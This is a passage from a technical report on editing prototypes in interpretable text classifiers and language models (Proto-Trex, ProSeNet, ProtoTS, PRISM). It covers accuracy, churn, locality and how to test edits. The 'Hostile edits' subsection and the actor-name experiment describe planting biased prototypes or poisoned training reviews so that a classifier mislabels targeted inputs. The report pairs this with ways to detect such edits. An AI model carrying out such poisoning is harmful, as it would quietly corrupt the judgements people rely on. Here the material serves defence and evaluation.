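Twelve answers also leave some doubt about which choice is most popular. If 55% of all workers would pick one prototype and 45% another, a panel of 12 would favour the first only about 63% of the time, with ties broken at random. A new panel could therefore reverse the result for some questions even if the model had not changed.

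### What the workers' answers measure

The questions tested whether people found the matched prototype similar to the review, not whether the model labelled the review correctly. A model could match a complaint about cold soup with a prototype about cold food, which would count as a success, and still label the review positive because of its class weights.

Even as a measure of similarity, the percentages are hard to interpret. Random guessing among the three prototypes would give about 33%, and the model did far better than that in both rounds. But sentiment alone could account for much of its success. Suppose half the prototypes are positive and half negative, the model always matches a review with a prototype of the same sentiment, and the workers have no preference among prototypes that share it. The two random prototypes then fall into three cases:

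| Random prototypes with the same sentiment as the review | Probability | Chance that the workers choose the model's match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The expected agreement is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12, or about 58%. With only 61 questions, neither 61.8% nor 68.2% is clearly above this. A stricter test would draw all three prototypes from the same class, so that workers had to compare what the reviews were about or how strongly they were worded.

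Some rise was also to be expected because the workers' rule was to replace a prototype with a more representative review from its neighbourhood, and the questions test whether prototypes resemble the reviews near them. If the model used its prototypes equally often, about 14 of the 61 questions in the first round would have involved one of the 18 prototypes that the workers later edited. An improvement confined to those questions would mean about four more hits out of 14. The published percentages combine edited and unedited prototypes, so they do not show whether the improvement occurred among the edited ones.

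The results are more uncertain because there was no control retrain. Prototypes could have drifted during the refit, changing which one was closest even for reviews far from every edit. Longer training could have produced some of the rise in agreement and all of the 0.1-point rise in accuracy.

### Nine edits to one Proto-Trex prototype

As a control, Friedrich and colleagues retrained the class weights of their SBERT model for as many epochs as the edits required, without changing any prototype. They compared this with nine edits to one of the model's ten Yelp prototypes, a complaint about customer service and safety features.

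No outside users took part. Friedrich and colleagues imagined a dissatisfied user and supplied the replacement, "They offer a bad service.", themselves. The table gives balanced accuracy on the test set:

| Treatment | Accuracy (%) | Difference from control retrain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 93.64 | 0.00 |
| Control retrain | 93.64 | 0.00 |
| Prune | 93.64 | 0.00 |
| Remove | 93.61 | −0.03 |
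| Add the new sentence and keep the old prototype | 93.79 | +0.15 |
| Replace the old prototype with the new sentence | 93.78 | +0.14 |
| Re-initialise | 93.80 | +0.16 |
| Fine-tune | 93.81 | +0.17 |
| Soft replacement, c = 0.5 | 93.81 | +0.17 |
| Soft replacement, c = 0.9 | 93.79 | +0.15 |
| Soft replacement, c = 1.0 | 93.79 | +0.15 |

The test set contained at most 30,000 reviews. At that size, the best result would mean about 50 more correct labels than the control, and removal would mean about 9 fewer than the control.

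The old prototype evidently mattered very little once the class weights had adapted. Removing it without a replacement lowered the score by 0.03 points. When the new sentence was in the model, also keeping the old prototype changed the score by only 0.01 points. The prototype's contribution may have been large but easy to replace, which would explain why Friedrich and colleagues call it influential in one place and redundant in another.

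The highest accuracy, 93.81%, was also achieved without the user's sentence entering the model. Fine-tuning reached it when the user had only marked the prototype as unsatisfactory, and soft replacement at c = 0.5 produced the same prototype and the same accuracy. When the user's sentence did enter the model, accuracy was 93.78% or 93.79%.

The gains are so similar that the content of the new prototype may hardly matter. The control retrain did not test this, because it only trained the class weights further. That brought no improvement, as one would expect if the weights already fitted the prototypes well. A direct test would replace the old prototype with another negative review chosen at random. If that also added about 0.15 points, the gain would come from giving the model a new point of comparison, not from the user's judgement.

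Friedrich and colleagues conclude that users can get an explanation they prefer without losing accuracy. Their results support the accuracy claim for this prototype, but they did not ask anyone to rate the explanations before and after the edit. "They offer a bad service." is easier to read than the original 25 words, but readers learn little from it except that the review is negative, which the label already shows.

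### How the gains compare with ordinary variation

Training the same network again from a different random start usually changes its accuracy slightly. Friedrich and colleagues report averages over five runs for their models before and after interaction, with confidence intervals:

| Encoder and dataset | Before interaction (%) | After interaction (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, Yelp | 93.59 ± 0.16 | 93.81 ± 0.03 | +0.22 |
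| SBERT, film reviews | 80.05 ± 0.26 | 80.24 ± 0.31 | +0.19 |
| SBERT, toxic comments | 73.19 ± 0.71 | 73.36 ± 0.78 | +0.17 |
| GPT-2, Yelp | 95.32 ± 0.06 | 95.25 ± 0.11 | −0.07 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 84.57 ± 0.31 | 84.80 ± 0.17 | +0.23 |
| GPT-2, toxic comments | 84.14 ± 0.88 | 84.51 ± 0.93 | +0.37 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least five of six would change in the same direction about 22% of the time. The intervals overlap in every comparison except SBERT on Yelp.

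The 0.22-point gain in that exception may overstate the effect of the edit. The interval shrinks from ±0.16 before interaction to ±0.03 after it, although editing one prototype should not remove the differences between five separately trained models. The five edited runs probably all started from the same trained model. The unedited model in the list of nine edits scored 93.64%, 0.05 points above the five-run average, so about a quarter of the gain may come from a slightly better starting model.

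The remaining 0.17 points could still be a real gain for that model. Among the nine edits, runs that ended with the same prototypes differed by only 0.01 points, so refitting seems to add little noise. But 0.17 is about the size of the ±0.16 interval for the unedited models, so retraining the network from another random start, without any edits, could easily produce as large a change.

### Whether edited models used better reasons

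Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether their film-review models relied on the words that people consider important. The dataset marks the words that justify each label, so the researchers deleted these words and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. A large fall means the model had depended on them.

The fall was about the same after editing, going from 0.22 to 0.21 for SBERT and from 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-2. It should have grown if editing had taught the models to use the reasons people give. When the researchers kept only the marked words and deleted the rest, the edited and unedited models had the same results to two decimal places.

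A second test removed the most influential prototype separately for each review, as in the experiment described earlier on unedited models. Editing appears to have made the models somewhat less dependent on a single prototype:

| Model | Loss of accuracy before interaction (points) | Loss of accuracy after interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-2 | 34.7 | 29.1 |

The change for SBERT is small, and Friedrich and colleagues give no intervals for this test. The 5.6-point change for GPT-2 looks more substantial, but it could come from the refit spreading weight more evenly rather than from the content of the edits. When a model depends less on one prototype, a later deletion is safer, but an explanation that shows only the top prototype covers less of the evidence.

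### ProtoSteer's case studies

The workers in the ProSeNet study and the user imagined by Friedrich and colleagues needed no specialist knowledge. Ming and colleagues instead evaluated ProtoSteer with domain experts, using case studies and interviews on text sentiment and vehicle fault logs. They report that the experts' involvement helped produce more interpretable models with concise prototypes, at similar accuracy.

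ProtoSteer's reported benefit was in interpretability, a more modest result than some later descriptions suggest. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, for example, describes the retraining after an edit as "for performance gain".

The experts' edits may have improved the model even if accuracy stayed similar. If a dangerous fault occurs in one log out of a thousand, an edit that takes the model from missing every case to catching them all raises overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A better measure would be how many of the rare cases the model catches before and after the edit, but the test set would need to contain enough of them. At that rate, 2,000 logs would contain about two.

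Case studies and interviews work well for finding out whether specialists can use a tool and which edits they want to make, but less well for measuring the effects of those edits. An expert who has just improved a prototype may judge the result favourably regardless of how the refit affected the rest of the model. It can also be hard to see that the model has changed at all, and experts who tried ProtoExplorer, the deepfake system, told de Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues that it should make this clearer.

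### Splitting a prototype in a forecasting model

In a more recent test, Peng and colleagues applied the forecasting model ProtoTS to a synthetic dataset of electricity demand, with readings every 15 minutes over three years. The model takes four days of demand, together with weather and calendar data, and forecasts the next day as a curve of 96 points.

For one of the dataset's four regions, Peng and colleagues trained a model with six broad prototypes, such as summer days and holidays, then split each into two narrower ones. The holiday prototype became one for Spring Festival (the Chinese New Year holiday) and one for other holidays. They knew that demand differs between the days before the festival and the festival itself, so they split the Spring Festival prototype in two. In this report's terms, that last split is a deletion followed by two additions.

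The two new prototypes learned different curves. One stays active throughout the festival period. The other begins on the first day of the lunar year and gains influence each day. Its curve has lower daytime demand and a stronger evening peak, as people stay at home. Averaged over five random starts, the mean squared error on forecasts for the festival period, which the edit was meant to improve, fell by about 9%, from 0.099 to 0.090.

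The size of the gain is uncertain because Peng and colleagues give no spread for the festival forecasts. For the whole region, the error was 0.093 with a standard deviation of 0.0074 over five starts. If the festival forecasts varied as much, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages would be about 0.0047. The gain would then be 1.9 standard errors, short of the 2.3 or so needed for significance with so few runs. Comparing the two versions start by start might give a clearer result, but forecasts for a short holiday could vary more than those for the whole region. The main results table lists an error of 0.085 for the region, 0.008 below the five-run average, so the choice of run can change the error almost as much as the edit did.

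It is also unclear how much of the gain came from knowing about the festival. A split gives the model an extra curve to fit, which can reduce the error no matter who suggests the split. When Peng and colleagues removed the hierarchy of broad and narrow prototypes, the error for the region rose from 0.085 to 0.089.

ProtoTS has an automatic rule for choosing which prototypes to split. For each prototype, the program averages the forecast error over the training examples for which that prototype is among the most similar. It then selects the prototypes with the highest averages. Comparing the expert's choice with this rule's choice would have been useful, because any further reduction in error from the expert's choice would measure what the expert contributed.

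Peng and colleagues describe the split as an expert edit, but they made it themselves. They recruited 24 other people for a separate study of understanding. Participants saw a forecast with its explanation and were asked to infer facts about the input, such as the season or whether the day was a public holiday. They answered 77% of the questions correctly with ProtoTS, compared with 64% and 62% with two other interpretable forecasting models. Guessing would have given about 46% on the four questions in the published questionnaire, one of which had three options and the others two. ProtoTS scored 73 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 30 and 39 for the other two models.

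Users need to be able to read prototypes before they edit them, and these participants evidently read them better than the alternatives. But no participant edited a prototype, so the study did not test whether ordinary users would choose edits that improve the forecasts.

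## Testing how far an edit reaches, and why edits fail

An edit can change thousands of predictions and leave accuracy almost unchanged, because the predictions it corrects and the ones it makes wrong cancel out. To measure an edit's reach, a user has to compare the model's output on each input before and after the edit, and account for the changes that retraining alone would cause.

### What a small rise in accuracy can hide

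When Friedrich and colleagues added "They offer a bad service." to their Yelp model, balanced accuracy rose from 93.64% to 93.79%. If the test set has the maximum of 30,000 reviews, half positive and half negative, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, and the edit reduced the number of misclassified reviews by a net 45, from 1,908 to 1,863.

A net gain of 45 correct labels could mean that 45 wrong labels became right and no others changed, or that all 1,908 errors became right and 1,863 right labels became wrong. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the first changes 45 predictions and the second changes 3,771, or 12.6% of the test set.

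The same limits apply to any two-label classifier with a reasonably low error rate. The number of changed predictions is at least the difference between the error counts before and after the edit, and at most their sum. An edit that left accuracy at exactly 93.64% could have changed as many as 3,816 predictions. The actual edit probably changed close to the minimum number, because the encoder and the other prototypes stayed fixed, but the accuracy figures are not enough to confirm that.

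Studies that count individual changes often find many of them even when overall accuracy rises only slightly. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two successive versions of Llama, a family of open language models, 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher. It did better on 11.0% of the questions and worse on 10.3%, counting only differences larger than the randomness of the answers would explain. *MUSCLE* (2024), which studies updates to language models, reports more newly wrong answers when the old and new versions were closer in accuracy, so a smaller gain is not necessarily safer. These updates replaced the whole model, so a single prototype edit should usually cause fewer changes.

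### Generality, locality and churn

Researchers who edit facts stored in language models, such as where a person works, usually check whether the edited question now gets the intended answer, whether rephrased versions get it too (generality), and whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same (locality). *MuEdit* (2026) includes an example close to review classification, in which the edit teaches a model that "far too tragic to merit such superficial treatment" is negative. Generality is the accuracy on reworded versions of such prompts.

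*MuEdit* uses "specificity" for success on the edited question, while other papers use it for locality. Papers also score locality in two ways. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) counts how often the edited model gives the same prediction as before the edit. Other studies count how often its answer is correct, which brings back the problem with accuracy.

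Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, compared the two approaches. They made 2,000 edits to a Llama model and varied the strength of a penalty that protects its other knowledge. The edited model's top prediction matched the original's on 95.4% of unrelated questions with the strongest protection, but on only 74.1% with the weakest. The share of correct answers rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, both above the unedited model's 21.3%. Checking only for correct answers would therefore have missed a more than fivefold increase in changed predictions, from 4.6% to 25.9%.

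Prediction churn comes from research on retraining. It is the share of inputs that get different labels from two models trained for the same task. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) separates newly correct labels (positive flips) from newly wrong ones (negative flips). With two classes, and with each kind of flip as a share of all inputs:

churn = positive flips + negative flips

change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

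Churn can be high even without an edit. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained ten models on random resamples of the same training set and compared all 45 pairs. Across nine chemistry datasets, the average difference in accuracy between two models was 1.3 to 4.2 points, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules. Resampling the data probably adds to the disagreement, so retraining on unchanged data as a control should produce less.

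Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) provide a closer comparison for reviews in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, two runs agreed on 98.1% of labels on average. At that rate, 570 of 30,000 restaurant reviews would change label without any edit. For some other language tasks, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that changing only the seed could turn up to 3.56% of predictions from right to wrong.

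These studies trained the whole network. Refitting only the class weights is a convex problem, so repeated runs should give far more similar results if they train for long enough. The control retrain therefore has to train the same parts of the model as the refit to give the right baseline.

Editing a fact specifies an intended answer, but deleting a prototype does not specify a label for any input, so generality has to be measured somewhat differently. The user has to state the expected effect in advance, such as "reviews like this one should become less negative". Generality is then the share of similar reviews whose scores move that way.

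### A procedure for testing an edit

The procedure needs a fixed set of test inputs. Most need no labels, since the aim is to see whether the model's output changed.

1. Write down which inputs the edit should affect and in which direction. Save the model and its class totals for every test input.
2. Make the edit and record the class totals again before any refit.
3. Refit the edited model five times with different random seeds.
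4. Run five control retrains from the saved model, with the same seeds, settings and number of epochs but no edit.
5. Compare all ten resulting models with the saved one. For each group of inputs described below, count the changed labels and average the change in the lead (the negative total minus the positive total).

A label changes only when the lead crosses zero, so comparing labels can miss an edit's effect. If P(negative) falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the label stays the same, but the lead drops from 2.94 to 0.41 and the next edit may flip the label. In Cacioli's data, 42% of the questions on which the Llama models had reliably changed showed no change when each model answered only once.

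A control retrain shows the effect of training for longer, but not the effect of making an arbitrary edit. When the edit replaces a prototype, the random replacement suggested earlier shows that second effect. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a similar control, a "random teacher" that accepts or rejects proposed training images at random. If human feedback does no better than the random teacher, the improvement came from the extra images.

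The user can test an edit's generality with paraphrases of the edited text. A language model can write a hundred or so, and the user should check that they keep the meaning. After a revision, the user needs paraphrases of both the old text and the new one.

**Bands of distance** show how quickly an edit's effect fades with distance from the edited prototype. The program sorts the test inputs by distance from that prototype and splits them into, say, the nearest 1%, the next 9% and the rest. It should measure distance in the saved model, so that prototype drift during the refit cannot move an input into another band.

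Research on language models supports this grouping. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) edited facts in three models with five methods. Before each edit, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector of the fact to be edited and the vectors of other facts. The more similar another fact was to the edited one, the more its output tended to shift, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92. These correlations may be somewhat inflated because the researchers chose test pairs that covered a wide range of shifts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also found more unwanted changes close to an edit, and more where the facts to be preserved lay close together. A user with limited time should therefore sample most heavily near the edited prototype.

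**Unrelated inputs** test locality. The user should define them by subject before seeing any results. For a prototype about rude staff, they might be reviews that never mention staff. Some may be close to the prototype in latent space. These are especially informative because they show where the encoder's similarity measure differs from the user's judgment.

**Shortcut cases** test whether the edit removed a bad reason. They need correct labels, and they come in two kinds: inputs without the shortcut, and inputs in which it points to the wrong label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, built such a test for film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into favourable training reviews and another's into unfavourable ones, in about 0.3% of the training set, and trained GPT-2 on the result. Then they tested it on three versions of each review:

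| Actor's name in the test review | Accuracy on favourable reviews (%) | Accuracy on unfavourable reviews (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original name | 84.1 | 69.9 | 77.0 |
| Name that matches the label | 96.8 | 87.4 | 92.1 |
| Name that contradicts the label | 54.3 | 33.4 | 43.9 |

Eshuijs and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the drop when a contradictory name replaces the original, here 33 points. An ordinary test set from the same source as the training data would not reveal this reliance, because most of the inserted names would match the labels and relying on them would raise accuracy.

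A real shortcut is harder to find than a planted one. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts and proposes surface patterns that should not matter. For each pattern, it writes a short true-or-false test in code, which a program can use to sort every review by whether it contains the pattern.

Users who suspect several shortcuts should also reverse them together. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows why with a simple linear model. Suppose sound evidence adds 1.5 to the correct label's lead and two shortcuts add 1.0 each. Reversing either shortcut alone lowers the lead from 3.5 to 1.5 and leaves the label correct, but reversing both lowers it to −0.5 and makes the label wrong. A user who reversed one at a time and counted only changed labels would conclude that neither shortcut mattered.

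### An example with invented numbers

Suppose reviews that name a waiter are usually complaints in the training data. A user deletes a negative prototype that seems to rely on waiters' names, then retrains the encoder and the class weights. **All the numbers in this table are invented.** Each is an average over five runs, compared with the saved model.

| Group of inputs | Number | Labels changed after edit (%) | Labels changed in control (%) | Change in lead after edit | Change in lead in control |
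|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the deleted text | 200 | 31.0 | 2.0 | −1.40 | −0.02 |
| Nearest 1% of reviews | 300 | 12.0 | 2.3 | −0.90 | 0.01 |
| Next 9% | 2,700 | 4.1 | 2.0 | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| Remaining 90% | 27,000 | 2.2 | 1.9 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Unrelated reviews | 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.8 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| Shortcut absent | 500 | 3.4 | 2.0 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| Shortcut reversed | 500 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

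About 741 of the 30,000 labels in the test set changed after the edit. About 574 also changed in the control retrains, so the edit accounts for roughly 167 of the changes. Of these 167, 29 are in the nearest of the three distance bands, 57 in the next and 81 in the furthest. The furthest band has by far the lowest rate of change, but it holds so many reviews that it contains nearly half of the changes due to the edit. A user who inspected only the reviews near the prototype would miss most of those changes.

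The change in lead is worth recording because it can reveal an effect that label changes don't. Among the unrelated reviews, 26 changed label after the edit and 18 did in the control, a gap that chance could easily produce in a single pair of runs. But the average lead fell by 0.20, and if the shifts in individual reviews have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average shift is only about 0.016. The edit clearly made the classifier rate these reviews as less negative, even though few have changed label so far.

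Subtracting the control's changes gives only an estimate, because the edit and the extra training can affect the same review. Averaging each review's lead over the five runs of each kind separates the two effects better, since random differences between seeds tend to cancel.

If the control retrains change too many labels, the user can try to make training more stable. Prastalo and Jablonka cut churn by 40% to 54% by averaging the predictions of five models trained on different resamples. If the encoder and prototypes are fixed, the user can average the models' class weights instead, which takes less computation. This is the same as averaging the models' class totals, because those totals are weighted sums. The result is still one model with one readable set of prototypes, but whether it would reduce churn as much is untested.

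### When other prototypes take over

After a deletion, the refit can restore much of the lost evidence by raising the class weights of other prototypes. The same can happen after a replacement. In the earlier example of the complaint about staff who know too little, two other class weights rose from 2.61 to 4.17 and from 2.02 to 3.01.

The replacement contributed 1.63 to the negative total, 2.38 less than the old prototype's 4.01. For this review, the two increases of 0.58 and 0.35 offset 39% of that loss, and the other prototypes may have offset more.

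Friedrich and colleagues ran a control retrain but published only its accuracy, so some of the rise could come from further training rather than the edit. Some could also come from shortening, if the comparison used the shortened version they made of this model's prototypes. That seems unlikely, because they print both texts in full and the similarity scores match to two decimal places.

When an edit fails this way, some unedited prototypes gain more weight than in the control retrains. To find the ones that matter, the user can multiply each prototype's gain in weight by its average similarity to the test inputs.

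Whether this shift in weights needs repair depends on the reason for the edit. A user who only wanted more readable text can leave the weights alone. A user who rejected a shortcut should read the neighbourhoods of the prototypes that gained the most weight. If those prototypes rely on the same shortcut, it is better to delete them all and refit once than to delete them one at a time, because each refit would shift weight to the faulty prototypes that remain. The user can also cap the remaining weights at their old values during the refit. This prevents the shift but loses any valid evidence that the deleted prototype provided, so the user may also need to add a sound replacement.

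Removing a shortcut can make a classifier mislabel inputs it had labelled correctly, even if no other weight rises. In Alavi's linear model, this can happen because one shortcut sometimes offsets another. Suppose sound evidence has a strength of 1.0, waiters' names 0.8 and review length 1.2. If the evidence and the name point to the correct label and the length to the wrong one, the correct label leads by 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. Without the name, its lead is −0.2, and the classifier chooses the wrong label.

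The removal still helps in the worst case, where both shortcuts mislead, by raising the lead from −1.0 to −0.2. In Alavi's simulations of the linear model, 98.4% of the losses that this theory predicts did occur, and image networks showed the same pattern. A new error among reversed cases may therefore reveal a second shortcut that the user should also remove, and does not prove that the edit was a mistake.

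### When the encoder relearns the shortcut

If the refit trains the encoder, the shortcut can return through vectors whose meaning has changed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) measured how quickly this can happen. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to find names of people, places and organisations in text, then disabled the half of its neurons that responded most strongly to place names. The F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.915. The neurons that took over had often already responded to words of similar meaning.

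The task required place names, so training reinforced relearning them. Training similarly reinforces a shortcut for as long as the shortcut predicts the training labels. Deleting one prototype is also a much smaller change than disabling half of the neurons, so the encoder may have very little to relearn.

This failure shows up as an improvement that appears right after the edit and disappears during the refit. In the invented example, accuracy on the reversed cases might be 71% in the saved model, 83% right after the deletion and 73% after the refit. The final gain of 2 points is consistent with the table, where 20 of the 30 changed labels became right and 10 became wrong. Without the measurement before the refit, the user would see only this small gain and miss that the refit had removed 10 of the 12 points gained by the deletion.

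Rising class weights can produce the same pattern. To tell the two causes apart, the user can repeat the refit with the encoder frozen. If accuracy on the reversed cases stays near 83%, the encoder was responsible, and keeping it frozen is the simplest repair. If the encoder has to change, the user can add a forgetting penalty or train on copies of reviews with the waiters' names swapped. The next test should also include related cues, such as job titles, because the model may now rely on them instead of the names.

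### When the displayed text misleads the editor

An edit can also fail because the user misunderstood what the prototype matched. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) provide evidence on this in *FIND*, where they asked crowd workers to debug text classifiers that had no prototypes. Each classifier was a convolutional network with 30 hidden features that detected short word patterns. The workers saw each feature as a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most and chose the class it seemed relevant to. If their choice disagreed with how the model used the feature, the researchers disabled that feature. They then froze the encoder and retrained the final layer, much as iProto-Trex does after a deletion.

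The word clouds worked well for these networks. Disabling the ten features that people rated highest hurt the model far more than disabling the ten they rated lowest, and on Yelp reviews the model improved slightly without the lowest ten. The results were less promising with a recurrent network, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that the word clouds may not have accurately shown what its features responded to.

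A prototype's text can mislead in the same way, especially in word-level Proto-Trex, where the text only approximates the vector. When this happens, the edit shifts paraphrases of the displayed text no more than random reviews, but shifts the inputs nearest to the vector a lot. To fix this, the user can undo the edit and judge the prototype by its neighbours, or first replace the vector with the encoding of the displayed text. This replacement is itself an edit and needs its own test.

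Even with an exact text, the user has to guess which part of it matters. Before making the edit, the user can test this by changing one feature of a neighbouring review at a time, as suggested earlier for ProSeNet's pizza prototype.

### When the editor is wrong

People can also understand a feature correctly and make a poor decision about it. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested this on gender bias. One classifier sorted short biographies into surgeons and nurses, and tended to get female surgeons and male nurses wrong. The researchers disabled about 11 of its 30 features based on crowd workers' answers. On the study's measure, the gap between the genders fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives.

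On a classifier for abusive language, the same procedure made the bias worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. The workers considered these features relevant to abuse, so they stayed enabled. One annotator then applied a stricter rule and disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced the bias on nearly every measure but lowered the F1 score by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on another.

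The workers had followed their instructions reasonably well. The problem was that a single feature combined a good reason with a bad one, as a prototype with a mixed neighbourhood does. To detect this, the user has to score groups of inputs separately and check whether one improves while another gets worse. Deleting the prototype removes both reasons. It is better to replace it with one that has only the good reason, if the encoder can separate the two.

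Another of their experiments shows how an ordinary accuracy test can make a good edit look harmful. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and had learned to rely on the names of frequent posters. The researchers disabled about 14 of its 30 features based on crowd workers' answers. The F1 score on further newsgroup posts fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but on religious web pages, where those names didn't help, it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. A user who tested only on newsgroup posts would probably have undone the edit.

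The gain was smaller for a sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews, because most of its original features were sound. It had, however, learned to associate phrases such as "my 3 year old" with praise. Disabling six features slightly improved its performance on reviews of music, other products and restaurants.

These experiments put each question to ten workers, which protects against one careless answer. When a single person edits, there are no other answers to offset a careless one, and Donnelly and colleagues had to reject the work of 20 of the 51 people in their image study.

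Mistakes can do more damage when the correction becomes training data, as in CAIPI. Alavi calculates what share of altered training examples can be faulty, in the sense that the alteration changed the meaning but the old label stayed, before the linear model fails on some group of inputs:

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

Here p is how often the sound evidence agrees with the label, and ρ is how often a given shortcut does. R is the sum of log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) over the shortcuts that the corrections do not cover, and σ(R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−R)). If p is 0.95 and one shortcut with ρ = 0.8 remains, the model tolerates faults in almost 17% of the altered examples, but only about 1% if two such shortcuts remain.

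Without any noise in the data, the limit can be even stricter. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single faulty example among 1,000 reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero, although regularisation restored some tolerance. To guard against this, the user can check a random sample before training. If 50 altered reviews contain no faults, the true fault rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 reviews with no faults.

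### Hostile edits

A hostile editor can change how a classifier treats one target while barely changing its average accuracy. Suppose someone wants every review of a rival restaurant labelled negative. They add a negative prototype that names the restaurant and, if the software allows it, set a large class weight by hand. If 30 of the 30,000 test reviews are favourable reviews of that restaurant and the edit flips them all to negative, accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 test reviews would contain about one of the 30.

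The sign of such an edit is a cluster of large shifts among inputs that share a rare word. To find it, a program can rank all available reviews, labelled or not, by how far their leads moved compared with the control retrains. A person can then read the top 50 and look for what they have in common. If the software has kept a snapshot, undoing the edit repairs the damage. Requiring a second person's approval makes such an edit harder to carry out.

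Letting the refit set all the class weights also gives some protection. If most of the reviews near the new prototype are favourable, training is unlikely to count it towards "negative". This protection fails if the editor can also add training data. In the actor experiment, adding about 75 reviews, or 0.3% of the training set, lowered the model's accuracy by 33 points when the names pointed to the wrong class.

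## Editing prototypes in language models that generate text

A language model that writes text is also a classifier, whose classes are the 50,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary. At each step it scores every token, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. In principle, a user can therefore edit its prototypes much as they would edit a review classifier's. Researchers have tried this with two recent models, PRISM and Prototype Transformer, by changing what the prototypes contributed without retraining the model afterwards.

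### How PRISM scores the next token

A direct copy of ProSeNet's design would give each prototype a class weight for every token. Ley and Adebayo explain in *PRISM* (2025) that the number of weights soon becomes impractical, since 2,000 prototypes and 50,000 tokens need 100 million. The largest PRISM model, with 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, would need over 800 million. PRISM instead stores each prototype as a vector and reuses the matrix W that a language model already uses to turn vectors into token scores, so the prototypes add only 26 million parameters in that model.

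For each token, the 1.6-billion-parameter model works as follows:

1. The transformer reads the text so far and produces a vector z, the final hidden state.
2. The prototype layer computes the cosine similarity between z and every prototype p_i, and sets negative values to zero.
3. It keeps the 32 highest values, called activations (a_i), and sets the rest to zero.
4. It multiplies each prototype by its activation and adds up the results, which gives an approximation of z.
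5. It subtracts the approximation from z. What is left over is the residual, r.
6. The matrix W turns the residual and the prototypes into token scores:

scores = W r + Σ_i a_i · (W p_i)

W p_i is a fixed list with one number per token. It plays the same role as the class weights, but it can contain negative numbers, so a prototype can lower a token's score. One prototype, labelled "Cancer", adds 4.43 to the score of "cancer" and 4.27 to that of "disease" at an activation of 1. At an activation of 0.3 it adds 1.33 to "cancer", which nearly quadruples the word's odds relative to a token whose score the prototype doesn't change. Another prototype responds to openings such as "The Riverwalk in San" and raises the scores of "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio".

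The 16,384 prototypes are too many for people to read, so a language model labels them from their favoured tokens and typical contexts. By Ley and Adebayo's count, more than half deal with word forms and grammar.

### Cluster centres and a residual

PRISM doesn't use projection. It is trained with counterparts of ProSeNet's clustering and evidence penalties, which bring each prototype near the centre of a cluster of similar contexts. A program then searches the training data for the contexts that activate the prototype most and displays them. In the 1.6-billion-parameter model, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest context was 0.943. Two vectors this similar can still differ by up to 0.34 in their similarity to a third vector.

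The residual is defined as whatever the prototypes miss, so the approximation plus the residual always equals z, and the token scores are the same as they would be without the prototype layer. Deleting, adding or rewriting a prototype would therefore change the explanation but not the predictions. If a user deleted a prototype and the program ran the six steps again, for example, another prototype would take its place and the residual would make up the difference.

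An edit therefore has to alter a prototype's contribution while leaving the residual as it was. PRISM's developers do this by adding a correction to the token scores:

correction = α · Σ_i a_i · (W p_i), over the selected prototypes

At α = −1, the arithmetic is the same as for deletion in text classifiers, with tokens as the classes. At α = 1, the contribution doubles, and at α = −5, the program subtracts five times the contribution.

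Editing prototypes can't change anything that the residual carries. In a small PRISM model trained on children's stories, removing all the prototypes raised the loss by 8.08, and removing the residual raised it by 0.64. The model relies far more on the prototypes, but a rise of 0.64 still nearly doubles perplexity, the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between.

Users can't easily add this kind of layer to a language model they already have. When the developers added one to a finished model and trained the new layer and a small adapter, the average similarity of a prototype to its nearest context reached 0.47 at best, against 0.99 when they trained the whole model with prototypes from the start. Models trained with prototypes from the start lose fairly little accuracy. Across seven benchmark tasks, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 48.95%, against 48.89% for an ordinary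 model trained on the same text. On a second training corpus, it scored 2.35 points lower than the ordinary model.

### Learning new weights for a task

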